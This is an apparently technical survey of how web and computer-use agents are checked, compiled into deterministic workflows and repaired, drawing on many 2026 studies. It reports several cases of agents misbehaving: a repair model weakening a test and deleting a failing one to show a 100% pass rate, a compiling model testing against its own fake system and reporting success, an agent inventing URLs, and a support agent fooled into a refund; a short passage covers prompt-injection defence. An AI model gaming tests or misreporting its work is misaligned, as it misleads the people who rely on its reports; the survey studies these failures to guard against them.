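The check itself also misses some changes. Xu's guard compares the area around the target, the whole screenshot and the list of windows. It caught all 180 staged changes that involved a new or raised window, but almost none of those that altered a web page without changing its appearance. A guard for web pages therefore needs to check the page's structure as well as its appearance.

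### When a model does the checking

Many checks are hard to write as fixed code, so some systems ask a model whether the screen looks right. Michelson, Bibal and Minton (2026), in *Agents on a LEASH*, divide a task into very small steps, each with a check before and after the action. To log in to a website, the agent first checks for a username field. It then types the username and confirms that the field contains it. If the text went into the password field, the username field is still empty and the second check fails. The agent does the same for the password, clicks Login and confirms that the Login button is gone. When a check fails, the agent exits and waits for its next run.

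The order of these steps is fixed, but a model finds the fields and judges the results. Michelson and colleagues used a model so that the agent would keep working if the website renamed its fields. They accept that the model will sometimes miss a Login button that is on the page.

LEASH was used to screen papers submitted to the *Journal of AI Research*, checking, for example, that each submission was a PDF and that its author list matched the one on the website. People reviewed the first 91 decisions and found 82 correct (90.11%). The mistakes came from misjudging papers rather than from clicking on the wrong thing. The agent often misjudged resubmissions that opened with a letter about changes, because it read only the first page. It also criticised authors' answers when it only had to check that they had answered. These errors had limited consequences because the agent recorded its verdicts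 in a spreadsheet and left rejections to people.

For comparison, Michelson and colleagues ran Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, three times on a private copy of the journal's site with five sample papers. One run was fully correct, one scored 60%, and one failed to finish. In the failed run, Comet made up six web addresses and visited them, and tried to call a programming interface. On the live site, it would have done this with an editor's access rights. LEASH was correct in all three of its runs. This is a small test, and LEASH had a program written for the task while Comet had only a prompt, so the results are better evidence for the value of fixed steps than for the value of the checks between them.

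*ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) derives the checks from the agent's own attempts. The agent tries a task and several variations of it five times each. A model turns the failures into conditions, such as "after entering the date, make sure that the field shows it", and the successes into fallback actions for when a condition isn't met. The resulting workflow is a set of written instructions, and a model still chooses every click. At each condition, GPT-4o judges from a screenshot whether the condition is met. If it isn't, the agent tries the fallback up to three times and then asks the user for help.

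The table shows average success rates on 15 web tasks and their variations.

| What the agent received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 24.2% |
| The task and a record of an earlier success | 41.4% |
| The task and a general plan learned from earlier runs | 48.6% |
| A plan with conditions, but no fallback actions | 50.1% |
| The full workflow | 70.1% |

Adding conditions to a plan raised success by only 1.5 percentage points, even though the agent could retry after a failed check. Adding fallbacks raised it by another 20 points. Liu and colleagues noticed that agents without fallbacks tended to repeat their first mistake, so detecting an error seems to help little unless the agent has something better to try. The exact figures are uncertain because another model judged which runs succeeded, and it agreed with a person in only 78% of the 45 cases compared.

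UiPath, which sells office automation software, uses a retry to correct clicks that miss. One model plans the action, a second turns it into coordinates, and UiPath's own image-recognition system identifies the elements on the screen. About 11% of the predicted clicks landed outside every element. When this happens, the system crops a 512 × 512 pixel square around the point and runs the second model again. The new prediction was different every time, but UiPath doesn't report how often it was right. It also notes that some clicks on blank space are deliberate, for example to close a pop-up.

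The method suits a click that narrowly misses a real button, but it could make a hallucinated control more dangerous. If the model clicks where it expects the missing "Save draft" button, the square around that point contains the real Save button. The first click does nothing, but the second may well hit Save and save the invoice. When the control might not exist, it is safer to reject the click and show the model a fresh view, as Wang and colleagues do.

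### Steps the model cannot skip

The checks described so far each test a single action. Businesses also need some steps to happen before others, and a prompt can't guarantee that order. Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes an early Salesforce customer-service agent that was supposed to verify customers before giving refunds. An engineer testing it typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund.

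In Salesforce's current design, a function checks the customer's identity, and the process moves on to the refund only after the function returns success. The model still talks to the customer and handles unclear requests, but it doesn't decide whether the customer passes the check.

Salesforce uses a bank transfer as an example. The agent asks for the two accounts and the amount. Fixed code checks that all three are present and that the amount is within the limit, and only then sets the variable "validation_passed" to true. Until then, the list of actions the model receives does not include the transfer. Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set this variable, because that would bring back the uncertainty the check is meant to remove.

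Gates can also fail through ordinary programming mistakes. If the variable stays true after the transfer, the action stays on the list and the model may call it again, so the code has to set the variable to false after the first use. Salesforce documents a case in which its platform skips the code that should run after the model's turn, including any essential check a developer has put there.

Salesforce's agents mostly call functions, which are easy to hide from the model. In a computer-use agent, the Pay button stays on the screen whatever the variable's value. The code that sends the clicks would have to recognise the button and block clicks on it, which is much easier when the model specifies clicks by element reference than by coordinates. The code would also have to block other routes to the same result, such as pressing Enter.

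### Finding missing guards before release

Shao and colleagues used their 11 patterns to build MALVAGUARD, a program that searches an agent's source code for missing guards without running the agent. Each of its rules pairs a kind of operation with a test that should accompany it. MALVAGUARD found a real defect in Skyvern, a web agent. A function performed an action on a page and returned "completed=True" without checking the page again.

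They tested the checker on 20 agents outside MALVA, in which they had found 112 defects by hand. It reported 150 defects, 86 of which were among the 112, so 57.3% of its reports were correct (precision) and it found 76.8% of the known defects (recall). A developer using it would have to review about three false alarms for every four real defects, and would still miss about a quarter of the defects. Some reports counted as false alarms may be real gaps that haven't caused trouble yet.

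MALVAGUARD found every known case in which code misread an action's format or sent the model too much text, because the missing test in those cases belongs right beside the operation. It did worse on missing progress checks, which often involve several files. It also can't assess whether an existing guard works well. In LaVague, for example, the guard that checks the centre point caused the failure.

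### A real control that is wrong for the task

None of these guards is enough on its own to establish that a click serves the task. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent that had to add adults to a Booking.com reservation clicked the "+" next to children instead. The button existed, nothing covered it, and the page had not changed. A check that only expected the number to go up would also have passed. Similarly, an agent on Google Flights chose "round trip" for a user who had asked for a one-way ticket.

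Code can catch such errors only if someone has written the request as conditions it can check, such as "adults = 2, children = 0". That is practical for a form that a company fills in every day, but much less so for a new request in plain language. If a model translates the request into the check, it can make the same mistake twice. An agent that misreads $530 on an invoice as $580 will type 580 and then check that the field contains 580. The check will pass unless it uses the correct amount from another source, such as the original purchase order.

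## Programs written by a model and run without it

Even with good guards, an agent calls a model to choose each step for every invoice. For 200 similar invoices a month, the model works out the same steps 200 times and can make a mistake each time. In a compile-and-run design, the model works out the steps once and writes them as a program. After the program passes human review or a test run, a deterministic executor runs it on each new invoice.

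The word "compile" comes from programming, where a compiler translates code that people can read into instructions for a machine. Here the model translates a request in plain language into a compiled workflow. For the invoice form, it might receive the clerk's request, a description of the page and a list of permitted actions, and return this program:

```
{
  "inputs": ["supplier", "contact", "amount"],
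  "steps": [
    {"do": "fill",   "role": "textbox",  "name": "Supplier", "value": "{supplier}"},
    {"do": "fill",   "role": "textbox",  "name": "Contact",  "value": "{contact}"},
    {"do": "fill",   "role": "textbox",  "name": "Amount",   "value": "{amount}"},
    {"do": "select", "role": "combobox", "name": "Status",   "value": "Invoiced"},
    {"do": "click",  "role": "button",   "name": "Save"},
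    {"do": "expect", "text": "Invoice saved"}
  ]
}
```

The program is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The executor carries out the steps in order and replaces the names in braces with the values for the current invoice. The program does the same job as the hand-written Playwright script for this form, but the clerk did not have to write any code.

Something still has to read the amount off each invoice, and if a model misreads it, the executor will type the wrong figure.

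### Hallucinated controls in the program

A model can invent a control while writing a program, just as it can while clicking. If the clerk asks for a program that saves invoices as drafts, the model may write a step that clicks the missing "Save draft" button. That step will fail in every run until someone removes it. But one test run or one careful reader can find it before the program runs on a real invoice.

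Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, studied a system in which models write and correct Playwright tests for a large business application. Over 126 days the system produced 300 reports, and 36 involved a selector or command that didn't exist. Lee traced these to six inventions, including labels that the application didn't use and functions missing from the test code. Because 113 reports contained no runnable script, the share with invented selectors or commands was probably about 19% among the rest. The model could not query the live page while writing a script. The system had tools for checking selectors against the page, but the model bypassed them when it first generated a script. Most of the inventions Lee describes caused time-outs, but Lee warns that such code can also act on the wrong element without an error. The study covers one application, and Lee classified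 all the failures alone.

Code can check selectors without carrying out the task. *Autonomous QA Agent* (2026) measures the element resolution rate, which is the fraction of a script's click and type steps that find their target. The invoice program has five such steps, so it would score 4/5 if "Save draft" replaced "Save".

A program could get a perfect score and still fail, because a selector can find an element the program can't use. *Finetuning LLMs for Automatic Form Interaction on Web-Browser in Selenium Testing Framework* (2025) gives two examples from model-written code. In one, the selector found the box around an email field instead of the field, and typing into it raised an error. In the other, the selector found a disabled or hidden phone field, and nothing visible happened on the page.

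A test run that checks the result catches more of these mistakes. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (Dhulipala, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each generated script for syntax errors, runs it in a browser, and then asks a model whether the last page matches the goal. On WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 websites, 78.2% of the scripts ran to the end but only 59.3% also reached the goal, so about a quarter of the scripts that ran without an error did the wrong thing. The system used GPT-4V, a model several generations old, so current models probably write better scripts.

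A test run can also do harm, because clicking Save creates an invoice. Dhulipala and colleagues distinguish steps that a system can undo, such as opening a menu or typing into a form, from steps that it usually can't, such as submitting the form or sending a payment. When a script went wrong, their system tried to return to an earlier point. This worked after 88% of clicks that only changed the view, but after 41% of form submissions. A company testing the invoice program would need a copy of the accounts, or a dummy supplier whose invoices it can delete. If it has no safe way to test a payment, someone should at least read the part of the program that sends it.

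### Agentic Compilation

*Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) describes a simple version of the design, in which one model call writes a program that runs without further model calls.

The code of a web page often runs from 10,000 to over 100,000 tokens, so the system first shortens it by up to 85%. It removes scripts, styling, graphics, hidden elements, and class names that tend to change whenever a designer adjusts the page. It keeps more stable identifiers.

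Removing hidden elements makes the model less likely to write a step for a control that users can't reach, but it could also lead the model to hallucinate a control. Suppose the accounting package has a confirmation box that stays hidden until the clerk clicks Save. The clean-up would delete the box, and the model would have to guess that it exists and what its buttons are called.

The model then receives the cleaned page, its address and the user's request, and has to return a complete JSON program without asking questions. The prompt includes an instruction to prefer selectors based on a control's role or a stable attribute over those based on position. If the task covers a list that spans several pages, the model also has to work out the loop that goes through them.

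Next, a person accepts, rejects or edits the program. Chundru argues that a reviewer can correct a bad selector in seconds because the program is short and readable. But a step like "click Save draft" looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know the form, so the reviewer should have the page open. After approval, the executor runs the program, waiting for each page to load and stopping if a selector matches nothing. Chundru proposes calling the model again if it stops.

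Chundru tested the system on three kinds of task. In the table, the last column multiplies the two before it.

| Task | Programs in a valid format | Accuracy when run | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract business profiles from a ten-page list | 46 of 50 (92%) | 98% | 90% |
| Fill in forms | 8 of 10 (80%) | 95% | 76% |
| Identify the technology behind a website | 47 of 50 (94%) | 96% | 90% |

Form filling is the closest of the three tasks to the clerk's job, and a mistake in it does more damage because the other two only read pages. It also has the least evidence, and it is unclear what the 95% measures. It may be a share of repeated runs or individual fields, but it can't be the share of the eight programs that worked, because a single failure would lower that to 87.5%.

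Some failed attempts produced invalid JSON. Others involved complex forms in which the answer in one field determines what belongs in the next. In a third group, the model chose a prominent element that can't be acted on. This is close to hallucinating a control, because the model treats a real element as a control that it isn't. Chundru expects human corrections to raise reliability to nearly 100% but reports no test of this. The tests used private company pages, so other researchers can't fully repeat them.

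Chundru's best-known estimate is that 500 runs of a five-step task would cost $150 with an agent and less than $0.10 with a compiled program. The $150 figure assumes that the agent reads 20,000 tokens at every step, or 50 million in total, which implies a price of $3 per million. With heavy caching, which makes repeated text cheaper, the agent's estimated cost falls to $15. The cost of writing one program is better supported, and ranged from $0.002 to $0.092 across five models. However, the comparison leaves out the reviewer, whose time could easily cost more than the model call.

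Chundru also has a commercial interest in the result as the founder of a browser-automation company, according to Selfotix's *New Feature Automatically Build Complete Workflows, Eliminating Manual Configuration and Technical Barriers* (2026).

### Typed workflows

A program that never calls a model has trouble with requests that need interpretation. To carry out "Move my wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier", for example, it must work out which alarm the user means. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, November 2026) proposes programs that call a model only at marked steps and limit what it may return. The paper sorts steps into three types by the kind of output.

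| Type | What the step returns | What runs it | How code can check the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXECUTE | The result of a calculation or an operation, such as a list of alarms | Ordinary code | By looking at the system it changed |
| DECIDE | One answer from a given list, a value on a scale, or a probability | A model built for such decisions | By comparing it with the permitted answers |
| GENERATE | Text or another open-ended value | A general language model | By its format only |

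The program is a graph, in which each step names the step or steps that may follow it. A simplified version of their alarm workflow looks like this:

```
1  EXECUTE   list the alarms                              go to 2
2  DECIDE    which alarm does the user mean?
                 one of the listed alarms                 go to 3
                 none of them                             go to 7
3  DECIDE    earlier or later?                            go to 4
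4  EXECUTE   move the chosen alarm                        go to 5
5  EXECUTE   switch off the other alarms                  go to 6
6  EXECUTE   report that the task is complete             end
7  GENERATE  explain that no alarm matches                end
```

A reader can tell before the program runs that it will call a model at most twice. At step 2, the model chooses among the alarms that step 1 found. It may pick the wrong one, but the run stops if it returns an alarm that isn't on the list. Similarly, if a model working on a form had to choose from a list of the buttons on the page, it could not choose a "Save draft" button that isn't there, and it could decline by choosing "none of them". Free text from a GENERATE step never determines which step comes next.

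To produce such a graph, a model receives traces, which are records of an agent completing the same kind of task. It also receives the rules for writing graphs and a working copy of the system with the data from those tasks. It writes the graph and the code for each operation, runs them, compares the resulting changes with those in the traces, and revises the program until the two match.

A test run is useful only if the program operates the real software or a faithful copy of it. In an early trial, the model instead built its own imitation of the system from artists it had seen in the traces, ran the program on that imitation, and reported that the program worked. In another trial, the program made every change correctly but never reported the task as complete, which the system required. García-Carrasco and colleagues added rules against both mistakes before the main experiment.

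That experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps with data for about a hundred invented people. It covered three kinds of task, with ten test instances of each that the model writing the programs never saw. The compiled workflows solved all 30, and the agent that had produced the traces solved 29. In its one failure, the agent changed the alarms correctly but gave an answer in the wrong form. The typical workflow run cost 98 times less than the agent's and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. Writing a program took three to five minutes.

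| Task | Model calls per run | Solved, program from one trace | Solved, program from three or more traces | Runs needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow artists of a given genre | 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50 |
| Move one alarm and switch off the rest | 2 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 41 |
| Remove songs by release year | 0 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 31 |

The savings must cover the cost of the traces as well as the model's work on the program. The sums are tiny because the agent used a cheap model and cost about a quarter of a cent per task. Over 10,000 alarm changes, the workflow would save about $15, so the gain in speed may matter more to users.

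A program written from a single trace was often too narrow. For example, a trace that moves a wake-up alarm earlier doesn't show that another user might want a bedtime alarm moved later. Three traces were enough here, but each kind of task had only six to eight different instructions, and every instruction in the test also appeared in at least one trace. The experiment therefore shows that the programs work on new data, but not that they can handle new kinds of request.

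García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled the same traces three times for each kind of task and got different programs. The three programs for following artists had 20, 15 and 19 steps, and some of the programs for removing songs called a model to interpret a phrase that another handled in code. All nine programs solved all ten of their test instances. The executor follows a given program exactly, but the model that writes the program is still unpredictable, so a company that has a program rewritten can't rely on its review of the old one.

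Most of the saving comes from reusing the program. In one comparison, a model read all the traces and wrote new code for each request. It also solved all 30 instances, but each run cost three times as much as the agent's. Using a large model for the DECIDE steps raised the workflow's cost sevenfold, but the workflow was still 20 times cheaper than the agent.

Programs operate AppWorld through 457 programming interfaces, which are functions with fixed names and documented inputs, and there are no screens to click. The engine checks that every operation in the graph exists before it starts, so an invented function is easy to catch. The perfect score may not carry over to software that has only a screen, because buttons and fields can move, change or appear late.

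### When the traces don't settle a decision

Traces show what an agent did but may not show why. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) presents a compiler designed to keep only what the evidence supports. For example, a request for money on the payment app Venmo needs an access code that only the login step could have produced, so the program has to log in first. If two actions merely happened one after the other, the compiler doesn't require that order.

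In three traces of such requests, the agent made 34 calls to the apps, while the compiled program needed 11. Much of the difference came from dropping calls the agent had made only to read documentation.

El Yadouni and Li tested the program on each of the three requests, allowing it only the methods that appeared in the other two. It passed all seven checks on two requests but only one on the third, for a total of 15 out of 21. The recipient in the third request was in the phone's contacts, whereas in the other two traces the agent had found the person among the user's Venmo friends. The program stopped without requesting money from anyone, which is much better than guessing the recipient.

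For another task, the compiler produced no program. The agent had looked up songs from a to-do list and changed a Spotify playlist, but the logs used the same name for adding a song and removing one, so the compiler could not determine which the user wanted. For the clerk, the equivalent would be a log showing that someone clicked a button on an approval page, but not whether it was Approve or Reject.

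TraceCompiler doesn't refuse every risky action. In the Venmo program, a model chooses how to find the recipient, so it could decide who gets the request for money. El Yadouni and Li recommend human approval for actions like this. They compiled only two of the 56 available kinds of task, so nobody knows how often the compiler would refuse. They had no executor for its programs, so they translated the Venmo program by hand and wrote extra rules to interpret each request. The 15 passes therefore don't measure the compiler alone.

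*FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) lets a program call a model for decisions that need one, but only at fixed points in the code. In the paper's example, an analyst updates a spreadsheet of rental listings every week and flags likely scams. Code fetches and merges the listings. A model works out which sheet "LA" refers to, judges whether a listing looks like a scam, and writes the closing message. Each call must return a particular type of value, such as yes or no.

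The method replaces many of these model calls with code. The program can record that "LA" means the Los Angeles sheet and call a model only for names it hasn't seen. It can also use a fixed rule in place of a model's judgment, such as flagging any listing whose poster asks for a money transfer before a visit.

They tested the method on 120 data-analysis tasks from WorkBench, built from 12 request templates. An ordinary agent was correct in 89% of runs, and an agent given written instructions from an earlier success was correct in 97%. The compiled programs were correct in every run and used about 70 times fewer input tokens. Their tool calls were identical across runs, and only the wording of their replies varied. The programs also solved all 108 tasks that had not served as examples. As with AppWorld, they called functions instead of clicking on controls.

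The perfect score probably overstates how well the method works. Programs written under the first version of the FlashScript instructions scored 88% or 96%, depending on what the model received. The improved instructions raised the score to 100%, but the researchers don't report testing them on a different benchmark.

A successful run can be a poor guide. In one task, the agent was supposed to calculate the percentage growth of a figure but compared totals instead. Both methods happened to give the same answer on that data, so the grader accepted the run. An agent given written instructions based on the run copied the mistake, and its accuracy on that type of task was 67%, compared with 87% for the agent without instructions. The model that wrote the FlashScript program had the general request as well as the run, and it corrected the error. Sabouri and colleagues found that programs written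 from a run alone worked on that instance but failed on some new ones.

*ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in every step. A user demonstrates a task in the browser, and the system turns the demonstration into a graph of subtasks that the user can edit. Ordinary code starts the subtasks in the right order, but an agent carries out each one and chooses its own clicks. This helps when a website changes or a task calls for judgment, such as planning a trip. However, the agent can hallucinate a control in any run, even after the user has approved the graph.

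Twelve people each did three tasks, one with ALLOY and two by other methods. Nine were satisfied with the first attempt when using ALLOY, seven when instructing a single agent in words, and ten when building the graph by hand. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance. All 12 then adapted their ALLOY workflow to a similar task within two attempts, which suggests that the graphs are easy to reuse.

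### Writing a program for pages the model hasn't seen

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) explains why screens are harder to compile for than programming interfaces. A click at the same point on the screen may open a product on one page and delete an item on another. Many controls also appear only after earlier steps, so a model that has seen only the first page must guess what comes next. Traces of past runs can help because they include the later pages. PreAct, for example, compiles a successful run into a series of screen checks and actions.

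Piet and colleagues propose instead to give each website a set of reliable functions, such as "add this product to the basket", and have the model write programs that call them. They examined the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of shops, forums and similar sites, and concluded that 81% could run as fixed programs with no model. The other 19% would need a model only to interpret text, such as product reviews. The analysis was theoretical and assumed that every site had a complete set of functions.

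Several of the same researchers then built such a system, Baya, and tested it on 581 WebArena tasks (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*). Baya writes a Python program for each request and tests it against simulated responses before running it on the live site. It completed 77.8% of the tasks, while an agent that chose each step as it went completed 66.7% with both the functions and the browser, and 55.1% with the browser alone. So about half of Baya's lead over the browser-only agent could come from having the functions.

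The design also protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a review or forum post. Baya's program is complete before it reads any such text, so the text can't add new actions. In a security test, none of the attacks on Baya succeeded, while 16.2% and 25.5% of those on the two agents did. The text can still influence choices that the program already allows, such as which product to buy.

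Baya took an average of 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 and 60 for the agents, because it wrote a new program each time. Reusing a program for similar requests would avoid most of that delay. The functions are a bigger obstacle, since Chow and colleagues had to prepare them by hand for every site. Where a site offered no programming interface for an action, they wrote Playwright code that operates the page. That code is a fixed script, so a redesign of the page can break it.

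## How a model repairs the program when the software changes

A compiled workflow breaks for the same reasons as a handwritten script. Several designs from 2026 keep the deterministic executor and add a supervising model that runs only when something breaks. Each model decision then has larger consequences, because a mistaken repair affects every invoice until someone notices, rather than the single invoice affected by an agent's mistake.

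### From a failed guard to a stored repair

When the vendor renames the Amount field to "Total", the executor finds no match and stops. It saves the page, the step that failed and a list of the steps it has completed. The supervising model receives this record and proposes a change, in this case a new selector. The system tests the changed program, then either stores it as a new version or keeps the old one.

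The list of completed steps shows whether the executor had already clicked Save. If it had, running the repaired program from the start could create a duplicate invoice.

Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ContractSkill*, describe the diagnosis in detail. Each step in their programs has a selector, an action, the values it needs and a check on the result. When a step fails, ordinary code assigns an error type, and most types point to one small edit:

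| Error | What happened | Usual edit |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | The selector matches no valid element | Replace or widen the selector |
| Wrong state | The page is not in the state the step needs | Add a check before the step |
| Failed check | The action ran, but the expected result is missing | Add a check for evidence of completion |
| Invalid input | The page does not accept the value | Correct the value |

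A fifth error type covers loops and time-outs, and a fifth edit adds a recovery action, such as closing a pop-up or reloading the page. The model makes one to three edits per round. To decide whether to keep the result, the system scores each version *s* of the program against the first draft *s*₀:

*J*(*s*) = Succ(*s*) − λ Cost(*s*) − γ Edit(*s*, *s*₀)

Here Succ is the success rate on a set of repair tasks, Cost is the number of actions or calls, and Edit measures how much the program differs from the draft. The weights λ and γ set how much Cost and Edit lower the score. A candidate replaces the current version only if it scores higher.

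Agentic Compilation, Chundru's design in which one model call writes the whole program, would call the model again when a selector matches nothing, a slow page or pop-up interrupts the run, or the output has the wrong form. The model would then replace the broken selector and keep the steps in the same order. The number of model calls would depend on how often the software changes, not on how many invoices the program enters.

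Chundru hasn't tested this over time and lists automatic recompilation as future work. He estimates that major redesigns happen once or twice a year and calls the need for recompilation negligible, but gives no measurements. Zhang, Yao and colleagues repaired browser tests that had broken much faster, with only 22 of 120 still passing after about six months.

*Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) reports that about 5% of its programs for live websites needed repair during the evaluation because a site had changed, and that a repair agent got all of them running again. These programs only read facts from pages, so a bad repair would produce a wrong answer but would not cause a harmful action such as a wrong payment. A repair began when a program raised an error, returned nothing or gave an obviously invalid answer, so a plausible wrong number would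 have passed unnoticed.

### ActionEngine's map of an application

Zhong, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *ActionEngine*, store a map of the whole application and write a new program from it for each request. The map is a state machine

*M* = (*S*, *O*, *T*)

where *S* is the set of states, *O* the set of operations, and *T* gives the state that each operation leads to. A state is a page template, so in an accounting package the pages for 10,000 invoices would form a single state. An operation is something a user can do there, such as opening the third invoice in a list or reading all the amounts. The map stores how to find the data instead of the data itself, so it stays valid when new invoices arrive.

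An agent called a crawler builds the map before anyone gives the system a task. It explores the site and records its page templates, then defines the operations on each page along with their selectors. It experiments to improve the descriptions, for example by checking whether a search needs an exact match. Finally, it runs the operations on the live site and fixes those that fail. In a live accounting package, that last stage could save or pay invoices, so the crawler would need a test copy.

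When a request arrives, the planner, a model, receives the names, descriptions, inputs and outputs of the relevant operations. It writes a short Python program that calls them, without seeing any selectors. If one operation ends on the invoice list and the next starts on a supplier's page, for example, ordinary code searches the map for a path between them and inserts the missing steps. The code then replaces each operation with its stored clicks.

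The executor runs the program one step at a time and makes no further planning calls. The program can still call a model for a judgment, such as whether a product review is positive.

If a step fails, the patcher, an agent with a browser and permission to edit the map, takes over. It can correct faulty Python from the error message, or look at the live page to find a control that has moved. The run then continues from the repaired step. If the map was wrong, the patcher corrects it too, so every later program that uses the operation gets the correction. A bad correction would reach the same programs, and Zhong and colleagues don't describe any separate test of a repair after it works in the current run and before the patcher stores it in the map.

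### How much ActionEngine's repairs contributed

Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 655 tasks from four WebArena sites. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was connected to a browser and was the strongest of the agents that chose each step as they went. All systems used Claude Opus 4.6.

| Site | Tasks | ActionEngine, crawler's map | ActionEngine, repaired map | Claude Code | Tasks to recover the crawling cost |
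|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 106 | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.4% | 39 |
| Shop | 187 | 80.7% | 87.0% | 79.7% | 44 |
| Shop administration | 182 | 74.0% | 95.3% | 74.2% | 101 |
| GitLab | 180 | 55.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 88 |
| All | 655 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 82.7% | |

With the repaired map, ActionEngine beat Claude Code by 8.5 percentage points. It took 27 seconds per task instead of 87, and cost $0.05 per task instead of $0.40. Part of the saving came from arranging prompts so that the model provider could reuse repeated text at a discount. Without this, a task cost $0.16.

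ActionEngine was 9.6 points behind in accuracy with the crawler's original map and took the lead only after the repairs. Zhong and colleagues made the repairs during a warm-up, in which they ran one task from each of the benchmark's templates, with details that differed from the test. They then switched the patcher off. The experiment therefore measures how well the patcher corrects a faulty map, but not how well it repairs the map after the software is redesigned. The warm-up also gave ActionEngine, but not Claude Code, practice on the kinds of task in the test.

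Many of the faults resemble those an update can cause. On the shop administration site, the patcher replaced selectors that failed to open menus and added waits for slow parts of the page. It also completed descriptions, for example by noting that saving leaves the user on the edit page. It added no states to any map, and it added more than two operations only on GitLab (66).

The crawls took from 36 minutes to over four hours and cost between $11.60 and $37.20. The break-even points in the last column of the table include this cost but not the warm-up, so the true break-even points are later. The success rates are hard to compare with those of other systems, such as Baya's 77.8% on WebArena, because Zhong and colleagues reviewed failed tasks by hand and accepted correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected.

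About 22 of the remaining failures involved search. One task asked for all open GitLab issues about the "OPT model". The planner had to choose its search words before seeing any results, and its search for "OPT model" found nothing because the issues had titles such as "OPT-175B inference". An ordinary agent could have seen the empty page and tried other words. The patcher could too if it were turned on, but ActionEngine would then work much like an ordinary agent on such tasks. About 23 other failures came from ambiguous requests.

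### PreAct's checks before acting and before storing

*PreAct* (Li, 2026) tests a program for each kind of task before storing it. A model creates the program from the record of a successful agent run, such as adding a contact on a phone. The program is a series of screen checks and actions, with the typed values as inputs. On later runs, the executor looks for the expected control before each action. A successful replay makes no model calls while it runs, and on web tasks it was 8.5 to 13 times faster than a fresh agent run.

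If a check fails, the agent takes over from the current screen and finishes the task, and a model compiles its run into a new program. The system then resets the test environment and runs the new program from the start. It stores the program only if the run finishes without error and the benchmark's grader confirms that the task is complete.

Li measured the value of this re-run test by giving agents the same tasks twice, with and without it. The table shows the average change in the number of tasks completed from the first round to the second.

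| Benchmark | Tasks | With the re-run test | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 6 | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| WebArena (web) | 12 | −4.0 | −5.75 |

Without the test, the agents got worse with practice because they reused programs that ran to the end and achieved nothing. One such program filled in the contact form and clicked Save, but no contact appeared. Li prints one contact program in full, and it suggests how screen checks can miss such failures. After typing the first name, the program checks only that the "Last name" field is visible, which it is whether or not the first name was entered. The equivalent mistake on the invoice form would be to check that the Amount field exists, not that it contains 500.

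The screen checks had less effect than the re-run test. In three paired comparisons on the phone tasks, they increased the number of tasks completed by an average of 0.67 out of 15, which could be due to chance. Li points out that the screens rarely changed unexpectedly during these short tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about changed software.

On the web tasks, the re-run test rejected about 83% of programs, which often left none to use in the second round. Li then let the agent start from scratch when that happened, and it completed 6.25 of 12 tasks on average. Muscle-Mem, a simpler system that replays recorded actions without checking them and calls the agent if the replay fails, did equally well.

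A company has no benchmark grader, so it would have to write its own test of the result. Re-running a program also repeats its effects, so a payment program would pay twice. Li suggests a read-only check, a trial run in an isolated copy, or a transaction that the system can undo, but has tested none of these.

The table compares the three designs.

| | Agentic Compilation | ActionEngine | PreAct |
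|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | A program for each workflow | A map of the application | A program for each kind of task |
| What starts a repair | A missing control, an interrupted run or output in the wrong form | A failed action or an error in the code | A failed screen check or action |
| What the model does | Replaces the selector | Repairs the step, and the map if necessary | Finishes the task, then compiles a new program |
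| Test before storing | None specified for repairs | The repair works in the current run | A full re-run and an independent grader |
| Measured after a redesign | No | No | No |

### Repairs that only hide the problem

A model that is allowed to edit a test can make it pass by weakening it. Lee saw this in a system that wrote and repaired tests for a business application. One test required a value to be exactly 5. In the fourth round of repairs, the model replaced this with a check that accepted any non-zero number. In another case, it deleted a test that kept failing, and the final report then showed a pass rate of 100%.

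Seven of the ten groups of tests in that study passed after an average of 4.4 rounds of repair. The pass rate may overstate how many repairs were sound. Lee recommends that a person approve any change to what a test checks. Lu and colleagues' edits avoid part of this problem because they can add checks but not remove them.

Some failures need no repair. Lee found that 40% of the reports included time-outs while loading or moving between pages. If the network is slow, a model that treats the failure as a fault in the program may replace a correct selector. The executor should therefore retry a step that is safe to repeat before calling the supervising model.

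*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) compares repairing a fault with stopping. Its 216 tasks involved counting records through programming interfaces that returned faulty data, with six kinds of fault that the repair method had not been designed for. Ordinary code made the repairs. A check detected a fault in 122 tasks. Of these, the repair gave the correct count in 38, no answer in 35, and a wrong count marked as verified in 49. A stricter rule that withheld the answer whenever the check detected a fault avoided those 49 errors but also lost the 38 correct answers. For invoices, stopping is usually better, because a clerk can process a stopped invoice by hand.

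### A renamed button that leads to the wrong repair

Suppose the compiled workflow saves an invoice and then clicks "Submit", which sends the invoice to a manager for approval. In an update, the vendor renames this button "Send for approval" and adds another, "Submit and pay", which pays the supplier immediately.

A change in the software may not stop the run. By default, Playwright matches a button if its name contains the text in the selector, so a program looking for "Submit" may click "Submit and pay" instead. No guard fails, so no repair begins. To prevent this, the program has to require an exact match.

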